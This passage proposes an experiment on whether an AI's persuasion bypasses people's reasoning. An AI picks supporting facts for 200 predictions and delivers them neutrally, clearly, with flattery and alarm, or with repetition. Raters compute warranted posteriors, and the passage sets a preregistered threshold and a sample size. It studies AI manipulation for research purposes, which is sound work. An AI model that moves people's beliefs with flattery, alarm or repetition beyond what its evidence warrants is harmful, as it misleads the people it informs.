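A full test could use the following design, which combines methods that researchers have so far used separately. Nobody seems to have run it.

1. The researchers choose 200 predictions that official sources will settle within three months, such as "the town's next water test will find more lead than the law allows". They word each prediction so that its meaning cannot change during a conversation.
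2. For each prediction, an AI collects true facts and selects the few that best support the claim that it will come true.
3. Raters see only these facts, in order and without the chatbot's wording. They estimate how likely each fact would be, given the earlier ones, if the prediction comes true and if it does not.
4. Participants give the probability of one prediction, do another task and give it again. They also report what they have already heard about the subject, and how often they would expect the AI to find such facts for a prediction that turns out false.
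5. The AI presents the same facts in one of four ways, which the researchers assign at random: neutrally, with a clear explanation, with flattery and alarm, or with a lot of repetition.
6. Participants give the probability once more and answer questions about what the AI told them. The researchers then explain the experiment to them.

The AI would be allowed to discuss the facts freely but not to add new ones. A second model would check each message before the participant saw it. Velez and colleagues used a similar check in their field experiment, where a smaller model identified closing paragraphs that brought up basic income in a forced way and the system removed them.

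The raters could be a mix of people and language models. They should not be told which participants changed their minds or how the AI delivered the facts. Researchers could check the raters' accuracy by including a few facts with known likelihoods, such as survey results with published error rates. They would then use ordinary software to calculate the warranted posterior for the lowest and highest plausible estimates.

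The repetition group tests the benchmark itself. If repetition changes people's beliefs, the benchmark should show more excess change from repetition than from a clear explanation of weak evidence.

### Calculating the source-aware posterior

The 200 predictions also offer a way to measure how informative the AI's cases are. The AI argues that every prediction will come true, but it should find better arguments for those that do. Suppose 100 of the 200 come true, and the raters had called the AI's case strong for 70 of those and for 35 of the others:

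| Raters' view of the AI's case | Predictions that came true | Predictions that did not | Source-aware likelihood ratio | Warranted posterior from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70 | 35 | 2 | 46% |
| Weak | 30 | 65 | 0.46 | 17% |

As in the Stick Contest, a weak case should make an informed listener less confident. This calculation needs no participants, so the researchers could use many more predictions than they test on people. They would need the larger number because, with only 200 predictions, the margin of error around the ratio of 2 would run from about 1.5 to 2.7. The ratio also describes an average case, and the AI might be more informative about water tests than about elections.

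The researchers would tell half of the participants how the AI chose its facts and how often strong cases had turned out to be right in an earlier set of predictions. They would judge that half by the source-aware posterior. For the other half, they would base the benchmark on what each person said they expected of the AI, and separately score how much the AI misled them.

### A threshold set in advance

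Analysts of such an experiment would have to decide how to treat answers of 100%, which likelihood estimates to use, and which participants to exclude. Each choice could change the result, so they should publish their choices beforehand, along with a rule for what counts as a possible sign of bypassed reasoning.

For example, the rule could have two conditions, both of which apply to people who received weak evidence. Compared with neutral delivery, the tactic must move people further by more than a quarter of a bit, with the whole 95% confidence interval above that value. A quarter of a bit takes someone from 50% to about 54%. The group's average belief, in log odds, must also be above the warranted one even with the highest likelihood estimates. The possible results would then be:

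| Compared with neutral delivery | Compared with the highest warranted belief | Most plausible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly further | Above | Possible bypassing of reasoning |
| Clearly further | Not above | The tactic had an effect, but the evidence may justify the new belief |
| Not clearly further | Above | Over-updating that the tactic need not have caused |
| Not clearly further | Not above | No sign of bypassing from these data |

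For people who received strong evidence, a similar rule with the directions reversed could detect tactics that make them dismiss it. The quarter-bit threshold is a judgment about which effects are large enough to matter, and other researchers might reasonably choose a different figure.

If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, a test would need about 560 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a bit. That standard deviation seems realistic, because *The Hidden Puppet Master* reported one of about 22 points, or roughly 1.3 bits for someone near 50%. Testing four kinds of delivery with two strengths of evidence would require eight groups, or about 4,500 people. Getting equally precise results for people who know how the AI chose its facts and for people who don't would require about 9,000, fewer than took part in the Google DeepMind experiments.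 The test would need more people if the effects varied a lot between predictions.

The main weakness of this design is that it restricts the AI to a few facts, when chatbots seem to be persuasive in large part because they can produce dozens of claims. The researchers could add a group that talks with an unrestricted AI, and have raters estimate the likelihoods of its claims afterwards. Those estimates would be less certain, and the group would have no exact neutral counterpart. But the restricted groups would show how reliable the raters are and how large ordinary errors are for the same predictions, which would make the unrestricted group's results easier to interpret.
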